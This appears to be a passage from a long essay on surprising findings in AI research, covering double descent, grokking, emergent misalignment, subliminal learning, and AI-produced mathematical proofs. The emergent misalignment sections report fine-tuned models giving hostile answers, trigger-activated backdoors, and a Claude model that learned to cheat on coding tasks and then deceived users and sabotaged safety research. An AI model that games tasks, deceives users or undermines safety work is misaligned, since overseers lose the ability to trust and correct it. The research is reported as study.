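In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and others kept adding parameters to a model beyond the point where it fit every training example perfectly. Test error peaked near that point and then fell a second time, a pattern they called double descent. Others had noticed the effect earlier, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025).

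A similar peak appears in linear regression, a method from the early nineteenth century. Suppose an outcome is the sum of 100 independent, equally important, normally distributed inputs, plus a little noise. A statistician has 40 observations and uses *p* of the inputs. If several sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, she takes the smallest. With a total variance of 1 from the inputs and 0.04 from the noise, the part she leaves out has variance *v* = 1.04 − *p*/100, and her expected squared error on new data is

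*v* × (1 + *p*/(39 − *p*))  for *p* up to 38

*v* × (1 + 40/(*p* − 41)) + (*p* − 40)/100  for *p* of 42 or more.

| Inputs used | Expected test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

With 40 inputs, exactly one set of coefficients fits the 40 observations, and its values are usually large because they have to match the noise. With 100 inputs, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest coefficients overall gives steadier predictions. The extra inputs in this example also carry real information, which is partly why the final error is so low.

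Double descent surprised only people who treated the U-shaped curve as a law. Ordinary probability theory explains the peak in this simple case, but it does not fully explain why very large neural networks do so well on new examples. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that double descent should disappear with suitable regularisation, meaning common precautions against overfitting such as stopping training early.

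### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and others at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock, where 9 + 7 gives 4. They trained each network on some entries of a table and tested it on the rest. In one experiment, the network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps but still failed on the others. Most engineers would have stopped training there. After close to a million steps, the network got the other entries right too. The team called this delayed improvement grokking.

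Neel Nanda and others later analysed a network that had grokked addition with remainders. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles, which gives the right remainder because a full turn leads back to the start. This mechanism had been forming gradually while test accuracy was still low. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, then helped to remove the memorised answers. The result was puzzling when Power's team published it because no accepted theory explained why a network with almost no mistakes left to correct would go on to learn a general rule, but the later analysis explained it for this task.

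Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking matters much outside the small sets of artificial problems where it mainly occurs. It weakens as the data grow, and to produce it on other kinds of data, researchers have had to start training from unusually large parameter values. Grokking also looks more dramatic when researchers plot accuracy instead of loss, as do some of the abilities that seem to emerge with scale.

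### What is an isolated puzzle worth?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in an online discussion that he had expected neither double descent nor grokking, but that as far as he could tell, they had had roughly zero effect on the capabilities of the best systems. Someone objected that all leading systems rely on double descent, since larger models keep doing better. Shah had the impression that developers stop training large language models before they fit their data perfectly, so the models never reach the second descent.

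Later work mostly supports him. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that double descent generally doesn't appear in the main studies of how language models improve with size, and that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Research on grokking did expose a numerical fault in softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and led to a more stable version. Research on double descent led to a rule for setting how fast each layer learns. Neither advance seems to have been decisive for a leading system. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes a language model that suddenly mastered artificial problems after a long period with almost no reward, but that model had been failing its training problems too, so the resemblance to grokking is loose.

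By June 2025, the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis had 7,272 citations between them. The hypothesis holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that would do just as well if trained alone. The known way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so the discovery doesn't reduce the work of training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has since said he doesn't think people should be working on it as a research area.

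Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that explaining such puzzles one at a time has little value. To show how easily such explanations can be invented, they rounded the parameters of some networks and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking. Someone could explain this with a story about hidden arithmetic in the data, but the story wouldn't help anyone build a better network. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use puzzles to test and correct general theories, as they used double descent to correct the textbook account of overfitting.

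They expect the objection that nobody knows in advance which theory will prove useful, and reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one. The softmax repair is a difficult case for their view, because few people would have studied modular arithmetic in order to find it. But they are right that a theory built to fit one finding deserves little credit until it predicts something else.

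### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before 2020, researchers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples, which changes its parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and others at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with its parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% without examples to 71.2% with them. The best fine-tuned system that also answered without looking up documents scored 60.5%.

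GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt contradicted the view that a network learns only while its parameters change. It was not a complete surprise, because GPT-2 had already done some tasks without special training. There was also reason to expect it, since ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, and a model predicts the next word better if it can use the pattern so far. Researchers at Anthropic later found parts of language models, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Copying can't account for everything GPT-3 did with its examples, but the general effect, though surprising, now fits the theory of how such models learn.

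### Emergent misalignment

In 2024, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe habits they acquired in training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls asking the fine-tuned model how well it was aligned with human values, without quite knowing why he asked. It gave itself much lower ratings than the original model did. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested checking whether those ratings were accurate.

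The training set contained 6,000 requests for code from apparent novices, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. On Filan's AI safety podcast (2025), Evans described how the trained model answered questions unrelated to code. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes gave dangerous advice to users who said they were bored. On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people although nobody had asked for that. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of attempts.

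The team called this emergent misalignment and trained further models to find its cause.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Misaligned in a minority of answers |
| Secure code | Misaligned in 1% to 2% of answers at most |
| The same insecure code, requested for a class on computer security | Mostly normal |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |
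| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Rarely misaligned |
| Number sequences with bad associations, such as 666 | Misaligned in some answers |

The experiment with the security class is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the request, so the flaws themselves can't be the cause. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever wrote it.

The team could easily have missed the effect. Betley found that it was very weak with 2,000 training examples. One of the questions that revealed it asks for three thoughts about humans and AI systems. The model gives a misaligned answer to it only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would see nothing unusual 60% of the time.

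### Asking researchers beforehand

After getting its result but before publishing it, the team asked other researchers what they expected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's description of the survey. Respondents saw a long list of possible experimental results that mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

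This survey is much better evidence than what researchers say afterwards, because the respondents did not know which results were real. But Evans calls it a "little survey", and respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be converted into bits. The ratings also depend on the wording. Praise for Hitler is more specific than some increase in harmful answers, so it would seem less likely even to someone who expected the general effect.

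After publication, some people on social media said they had expected the result. Mowshowitz thought most of them were misremembering, which would be consistent with research on hindsight bias. Others said they were surprised. One commenter would have expected a general loss of ability and perhaps unprompted offers to hack things when the subject was code. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the outcome.

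A more serious challenge came when *Nature* reviewed the paper and two referees directly disagreed, as the journal's *Peer Review File* shows. One found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising". The other cited 2024 work by Andy Arditi and others, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. The referee argued that if refusal depends on one direction, it is no surprise that narrow training can switch it off everywhere.

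Betley's team replied that complying with harmful requests is different from volunteering harm, and its experiments support that. A model without refusals would be expected to help someone who asks for bomb-building instructions but otherwise behave normally. The model trained on insecure code instead gave harmful answers to harmless questions, and it complied with harmful requests far less often than a model trained to comply with them. Arditi's finding may partly explain this behavior, but it did not predict it.

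### Explanations of the effect

The most popular explanation is that training can change the whole character a chatbot presents to its users. A language model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of writer, and later training makes one helpful character the default. That character is very unlikely to write secretly insecure code. Training can make such code more likely by making the whole character more malicious, which also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

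The team's reply to the referees summarises follow-up studies that found traces of this inside models. Wang and others at OpenAI found internal features that control the effect, including one for a "toxic persona" and others for sarcastic advice. Turning these features up or down made the model more or less misaligned. A little further training on good examples, even from another field, largely reversed the misalignment. The persona theory had not been built to fit these results, so it passes Jeffares and van der Schaar's test better than the theory of prime numbers does.

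*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead presents the effect as an erosion of safety alignment, the training that makes a model harmless. Erosion alone can't explain the effect, because versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training also became misaligned.

The persona theory has its own weakness, because it might also have explained the opposite result. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so someone who accepted the theory could have predicted that the model would become merely incompetent. The number of examples partly weakens this objection, since malice becomes more likely with each insecure program. Suppose that one programmer in 100 is malicious and always writes insecure code, and that the other 99 do so a fifth of the time. The chance that a programmer is malicious is then 5% after one insecure program and 97% after five in a row. But a programmer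 careless enough to put a flaw in every program would fit the data just as well. Nobody knows how common such programmers are in the training text, so nobody could have drawn a firm prediction from the theory before the experiment.

It also doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. The reply to the referees gives these rates of misaligned answers from a study by Chua and others.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
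|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Harmful legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Harmful security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | – | 48% |

Evans suggests that stronger models are better at recognising why an answer is harmful. But in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026, he says there is still no full explanation, including for why a network doesn't just learn to write bad code. He thinks a character who is evil only when writing Python is so odd that a generally bad one is easier for the model to learn.

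The size of the effect is also in dispute. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about one of the follow-up studies, complained that the most striking results came from hand-picked questions or from prompts that resembled the training data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that the usual scoring method counts several kinds of answer that do not show broad misalignment. Correcting for these problems would lower the rates but would not explain why the same code has a different effect when a user asks for it.

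It is less certain how often the effect would arise in ordinary training. Anthropic let a Claude model learn to cheat on programming tasks in a setting close to its normal training, and Evans reports that the model then deceived users and tried to sabotage safety research. Wang's team also found more deception and sabotage after training on cheating, but no broad misalignment. The team found that about 75% of the training examples had to be bad before insecure code produced the effect, though 25% was enough for medical advice.

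Emergent misalignment met Morgan's test when it was published in February 2025, but now meets it only partly. Researchers can find the mechanism and reverse the effect, but they can't yet predict which training data will cause it or how strongly.

### Subliminal learning

The number sequences in Betley's experiment had recognisable associations. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, including Evans, removed even those. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write thousands of number sequences. A filter discarded anything except plain numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the filtered sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

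Developers often train one model on another's output and filter out whatever looks harmful. They had assumed that a trait could pass to the student only through content that refers to it. The experiment contradicts this, because the student picked up both a preference for owls and misalignment from the teacher's numbers. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't encode owls in a way that every model can pick up.

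The researchers gave a mathematical explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that a small change Δ to these parameters gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table showing how much each output changes with each parameter. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

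Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different parameters.

Subliminal learning therefore did not really meet Morgan's test. It surprised people who knew the calculus but had not worked out this consequence, much as Turing was surprised by results after forgetting his own assumptions about voltages. The proof covers one small training step with access to the teacher's full output, while the experiment used long training on sampled text, so how strongly a trait will pass on still has to be measured.

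### Can anyone predict the result of an experiment?

If experts are usually poor at predicting the results of experiments, their surprise at any one result means little. Tests of how well experts predict results have mostly used routine experiments. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) found that simple statistical models predicted the scores of language-processing systems better than human experts did.

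*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether experts and language models could tell which of two research ideas from the same paper had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people assigned to each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, and random guessing would do as well as the fine-tuned system about 4% of the time. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is more reliable, but the experts did not attempt that set. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was close to chance.

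More recent models do better without special training. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five of them to predict how 288 proposed changes would affect programs for eight machine learning contests (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes. Its predictions and the real outcomes shared 49% of their variance.

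Bansal and colleagues say that all five models underestimate large changes, since Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 standard deviations for an improvement of two. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show this pattern, and even a perfectly calibrated one would find the largest results surprising, because those results are partly due to things that nobody could foresee. Judging a forecaster requires comparing its predictions with the average outcomes that followed them. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too bold.

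*SciPredict* (2026) tested models and human experts on questions about experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions, and experts on about 20%. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on 5% of those they considered least predictable. Although their overall accuracy was similar, the models were much worse at distinguishing predictable questions from unpredictable ones.

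All these forecasters were told which experiment to predict. Filan told Evans that it would never have occurred to him to test a model trained on insecure code for general malice, and Evans thinks others could have found the effect years earlier, in the original GPT-4. A prediction test can't measure the failure to think of an experiment, because whoever writes the test has already thought of it.

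## Are AI's mathematical results new ideas or faster search?

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, one of the first programs to do mathematics. It had to choose its own questions as it defined mathematical concepts and looked for patterns among them. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM started with about a hundred elementary concepts and 250 rules of thumb for building new ones and judging how interesting they were. It kept a list of small tasks, each with a priority and a reason, and worked on the most promising first. AM reached ordinary arithmetic and the prime numbers from simpler concepts. One of its tasks was then to generalise the primes, because they had turned out to be so useful.

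Mathematicians already knew these results, so AM was interesting only for how it found them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that its techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Their opening pages, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, describe researchers who publish a few impressive printouts with a theory that may not match the program in detail. AM's discoveries are evidence for its published rules only if those rules produced them.

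Lenat accepted the general point. He had written up 243 rules, but AM had about 150, some of them very large. He attributed much of its power to the tiny programs it wrote and tried out at a lower level. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established why it worked or where it failed.

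### Four things a proof can show

Current AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, but a correct proof doesn't show how inventive the system was. The system may have found an answer already in the literature, applied a known method to a problem few people had tried, or combined known methods that nobody expected to work together. Or it may have introduced a new concept that mathematicians can use on other problems, as Évariste Galois did when he studied equations through groups of symmetries.

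All four involve search in some sense, since a program that lists every possible proof would eventually find any of them. The early computer proofs were more plainly search. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to a huge but finite number of cases and having a computer check them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that people supplied the strategy and the computer only calculated faster. Later programs used trained models to choose which branches to explore, and Liu considers it debatable where clever search ends and intelligence begins.

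Many AI proofs are now written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check whether a proof is correct. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that this check doesn't establish whether the formal statement captures the intended problem or whether the result is new. Somebody has to check those by reading the statement and searching the literature.

### The Erdős problems

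The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website now often used to test AI. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, the model had searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that had gone unnoticed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI then said that the point was help with finding and connecting existing knowledge, not independent discovery.

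On 30 November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved problem 124, open for more than 30 years, in six hours. The proof was new, but Bloom noted that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao found that the easier version arose because Erdős left out a condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, but specialists had overlooked this for years.

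Problem 728 was a more substantial success. It is the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system working autonomously. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates into ordinary mathematics. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another, and the proof reduces this to a question about the prime factors of the binomial coefficient C(2*m*, *m*), the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*.

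A nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer gives these factors. The number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in base 2, and adding 11 to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3), which is 20, exactly twice. The proof shows that some *m* produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once. Sothanaphan describes the strategy as similar to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance soon extended his old method to reach similar results, so the proof applied a known method to a neglected problem.

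In one larger trial, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia screened 700 problems listed as open and addressed 13 of them, eight by finding earlier solutions and five with seemingly new ones. Liu counts four open problems that it solved autonomously. Only 6.5% of its answers were usable, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. If the usable answers are the 13, Aletheia gave about 200 answers.

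Even counting solved problems takes judgement. In another trial, Tsoukalas and others ran a formal proof agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that these nine statements came from seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously resolved. Two others are still open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant. For the remaining problem, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density".

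A problem can be old without being hard. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure until Bloom's website made them popular, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test. Such results are useful, but they mainly show that AI can work through a long list of problems cheaply.

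Other fields have neglected problems too. For *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) built a system that searches papers on Banach spaces for unanswered questions and tries to answer them. It did better than they expected, so they also gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and coding agents five harder problems that specialists had chosen.

One of the model's five proofs concerned points on the unit sphere of an infinite-dimensional space with complex coordinates. Mathematicians already knew how to find infinitely many points that are all more than 1 apart, even when points that differ only by a rotation count as the same. But the margin above 1 could shrink towards zero from pair to pair. The model proved that the points can always be chosen so that the same positive margin holds for every pair. Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked and edited all five proofs themselves, without a formal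 proof checker. They consider several of the results good enough for separate papers.

### Points at distance one

The unit-distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's list, has long been well known. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair contains two points, so there are about 2*n* such pairs.

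A grid can have more pairs at another distance. Going 1 across and 18 up covers a distance of √325, because 1² + 18² = 325. So does going 6 across and 17 up, or 10 across and 15 up. Counted in every direction, 24 moves cover this distance, so each inner point of a large grid has 24 partners, and the grid has about 12*n* such pairs. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √325 makes these distances 1. Other distances allow even more moves but need a larger grid, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

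Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed exponent *c* above 1, such as 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs is less than *n*^*c* once *n* is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some fixed *c* above 1, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of *n* points with more than *n*^*c* pairs.

The arrangements come from algebraic number theory. A grid point can stand for a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The number 325 allows so many moves because it factors in several ways among such numbers. Its prime factor 5, for example, splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The model used larger number systems, called number fields, which roughly speaking allow many more moves of the same length. It combined them with an argument based on a theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor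 Shafarevich, which mathematicians use to construct endless towers of number fields.

Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider it worthy of a top journal such as the *Annals of Mathematics* because the method is so novel. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, but he and Adamczewski call the solutions to this problem and problems 146 and 183 a "watershed moment". All three problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

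This is the clearest case of an unexpected combination of known methods. Mathematicians knew about number fields and the Golod–Shafarevich theorem long before this result, but they had studied the question mainly as one about points in the plane. In Morgan's terms, the result is surprising but not confounding, since existing theory explains every step. It still changed what mathematicians believed about the plane, which routine uses of a known method rarely do.

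Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This suggests that more than one company's models could find the construction. It is weaker evidence than a simultaneous discovery would have been, because anyone who knows that a conjecture is false knows to look for a disproof rather than a proof.

### Gowers's two accounts

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who works in combinatorics, tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in May 2026. The Decoder reports that he gave it open problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson on sets of whole numbers and their sums. Nathanson had an exponential bound for one problem and asked for a better bound. After 17 minutes, the model produced a quadratic bound, the best possible, by replacing part of Nathanson's proof with a more efficient alternative that is well known in combinatorics.

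A simpler problem shows how much such a replacement can save. Suppose someone wants ten whole numbers for which every pair has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 512 have this property, but a cleverer choice fits between 1 and 56. Each extra number doubles the largest power of two, while the range a good choice needs grows only about as fast as the square of the count.

Gowers then turned to a more general problem, on which the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal had already proved an exponential bound. Rajagopal considered the model's first improvement a routine modification of his work. Gowers asked for a further improvement, and the model reduced the bound from exponential to polynomial by fitting certain algebraic structures into a much smaller range of numbers while keeping their relevant properties.

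Rajagopal called the key idea "quite ingenious" and, as far as he could tell, "completely original". He also said that the model had used methods similar to those in his own proof. Both can be true, because a proof can use an original idea at one step and familiar methods elsewhere. He said he would have been very proud to have the idea after a week or two of thought, and the model had needed less than an hour. By his estimate, the surprise is largely how quickly the model found the idea. Gowers said that he himself had contributed no mathematics, and he compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

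In August, OpenAI announced results on ten major problems, including the first known example of a group that is not "sofic", meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate it well. Another of the ten was a problem about colouring networks. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. But he did not think language models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have let them produce a huge number of results.

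He considered the theory that the models are especially good at counterexamples, since almost all the most famous problems they had solved were solved that way. But it is hard to decide what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov refuted the claim that exceptions exist beyond every number *N*, by finding an *N* with no exceptions beyond it. Nobody would call this a counterexample, because the difficult part was showing something about all large odd numbers.

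The counterexamples differ in form and in how hard they are to check. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps that meet a certain condition never send two points to the same place. His three-dimensional map is a short list of formulas, and others confirmed it with a proof assistant within a day. Experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. The unit-distance counterexample is a family of arrangements, and checking it takes considerable theory.

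The origin of some of the ideas is also uncertain. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas in OpenAI's ten results may have come from their own unpublished work. If so, a combination that looks original compared with the published literature could still have a human source.

Something like a flood came in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. They came from about 4,000 attempted problems, or about 11 attempts per family. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. Liu's team ran its own verification program on 11 OpenAI preprints and reports mistakes in every one. The release makes Gowers's argument from the lack of a flood weaker than it was in August, but nobody yet knows how many of the manuscripts contain important ideas.

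### An equal budget for every problem

Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures. Tao added in a 2026 lecture that they often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human help, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark addresses most of these omissions by giving every model the same problems, tools and budget. Unlike the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the Erdős problems had no known solutions when Adamczewski and Bloom finalized the list in August 2026.

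Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems still open on his website, looking for those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Splitting two of them into parts gave 68 conjectures. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no internet access but with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dating up to 2022. It had one attempt per conjecture and could spend at most $300 and 72 hours.

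A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. By itself, this difference could be luck. If five equally good models had two successes between them, one model would have both about a fifth of the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and other settings, and it resolved five in at least one attempt.

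| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both. This is strong evidence that Astra could do something at this budget that the others could not. According to a first examination, it used three different arguments for each problem, so it was not just repeating one lucky discovery. Three of the five results are proofs rather than disproofs, which is slight evidence against the theory that language models are mainly good at finding counterexamples.

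Extra spending produced more solutions, but at a higher cost per solution. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three further solutions cost about $67,000 each. Astra made 172 more attempts on 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures, between two and five on each, and every one failed. A few failures on a single conjecture are weak evidence that it is out of reach, since a model with an even chance of success fails three times in a row one time in eight. Together, the failures suggest that most of the list was out of reach at this level of spending.

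The budgets were not quite equal. OpenAI had not published Astra's price, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's lower price, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding the $405 solution to problem 1. The Lean requirement may also hide some of the models' ability, because a model can have a correct argument but run out of money while formalising the standard results it needs.

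Problem 1 shows how hard it is to judge the ideas in an AI's proof. Erdős, who posed it at 18, called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections of members have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, which has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. Its proof used matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions.

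The disproof of problem 74 is elementary. The problem concerns networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that after a few links are removed from any finite part, two colours are enough to colour its points so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few links had to be removed. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to distinguish such a change from a significant new idea.

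### Proofs that people have not absorbed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it equals 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t*, so it becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a real fluid, viscosity works against such growth, which makes the question hard. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

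In September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that a flow can blow up. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost of roughly $6 million to $10 million. A single agent would have needed about a century to do the same hours of work, and the cost was at least 20,000 times the benchmark's limit for an Erdős problem.

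The Lean version compiled, and mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was correct. NPR treats it as a solution to the prize problem, while Liu points out that it covers only fluids with an added external force, though the prize's official description allows a smooth force in a proof of blowup. Critics also questioned whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and compiling the proof does not show that it does.

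On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a proof that a flow can blow up without any external force. They used AI heavily to write it, and its Lean library has about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote in November, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part was not public.

OpenAI's result was less surprising to specialists than to the public. The mathematician Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close, and OpenAI started its search after hearing rumours of success. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI had a tip about their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Until this dispute is settled, the proof is poor evidence that AI found the central idea. People have also learned little from the proof so far. James Maynard of Oxford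 said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

The exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of studies rely on, was challenged in late October. It concerns puzzles with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps, or about 10^30 for 100 choices. Known algorithms need about 1.31^*n* steps, or less than 10^12 for the same puzzle. If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms cannot bring that 1.31 arbitrarily close to 1.

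OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. The claims were still awaiting independent review when AFP interviewed three computer scientists who were helping to organise it. Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised, but Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted it for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning.

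By contrast, a physics result from September apparently used a familiar method. Physicists predict the outcomes of particle collisions from quantities called amplitudes, which they calculate as a series of corrections. Each "loop" adds a correction and usually takes far more work than the last. The physicist Matt von Hippel had challenged AI companies to go beyond the known limits with the computing resources of an ordinary academic. Anthropic asked Claude to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a simplified theory that physicists use as a testing ground.

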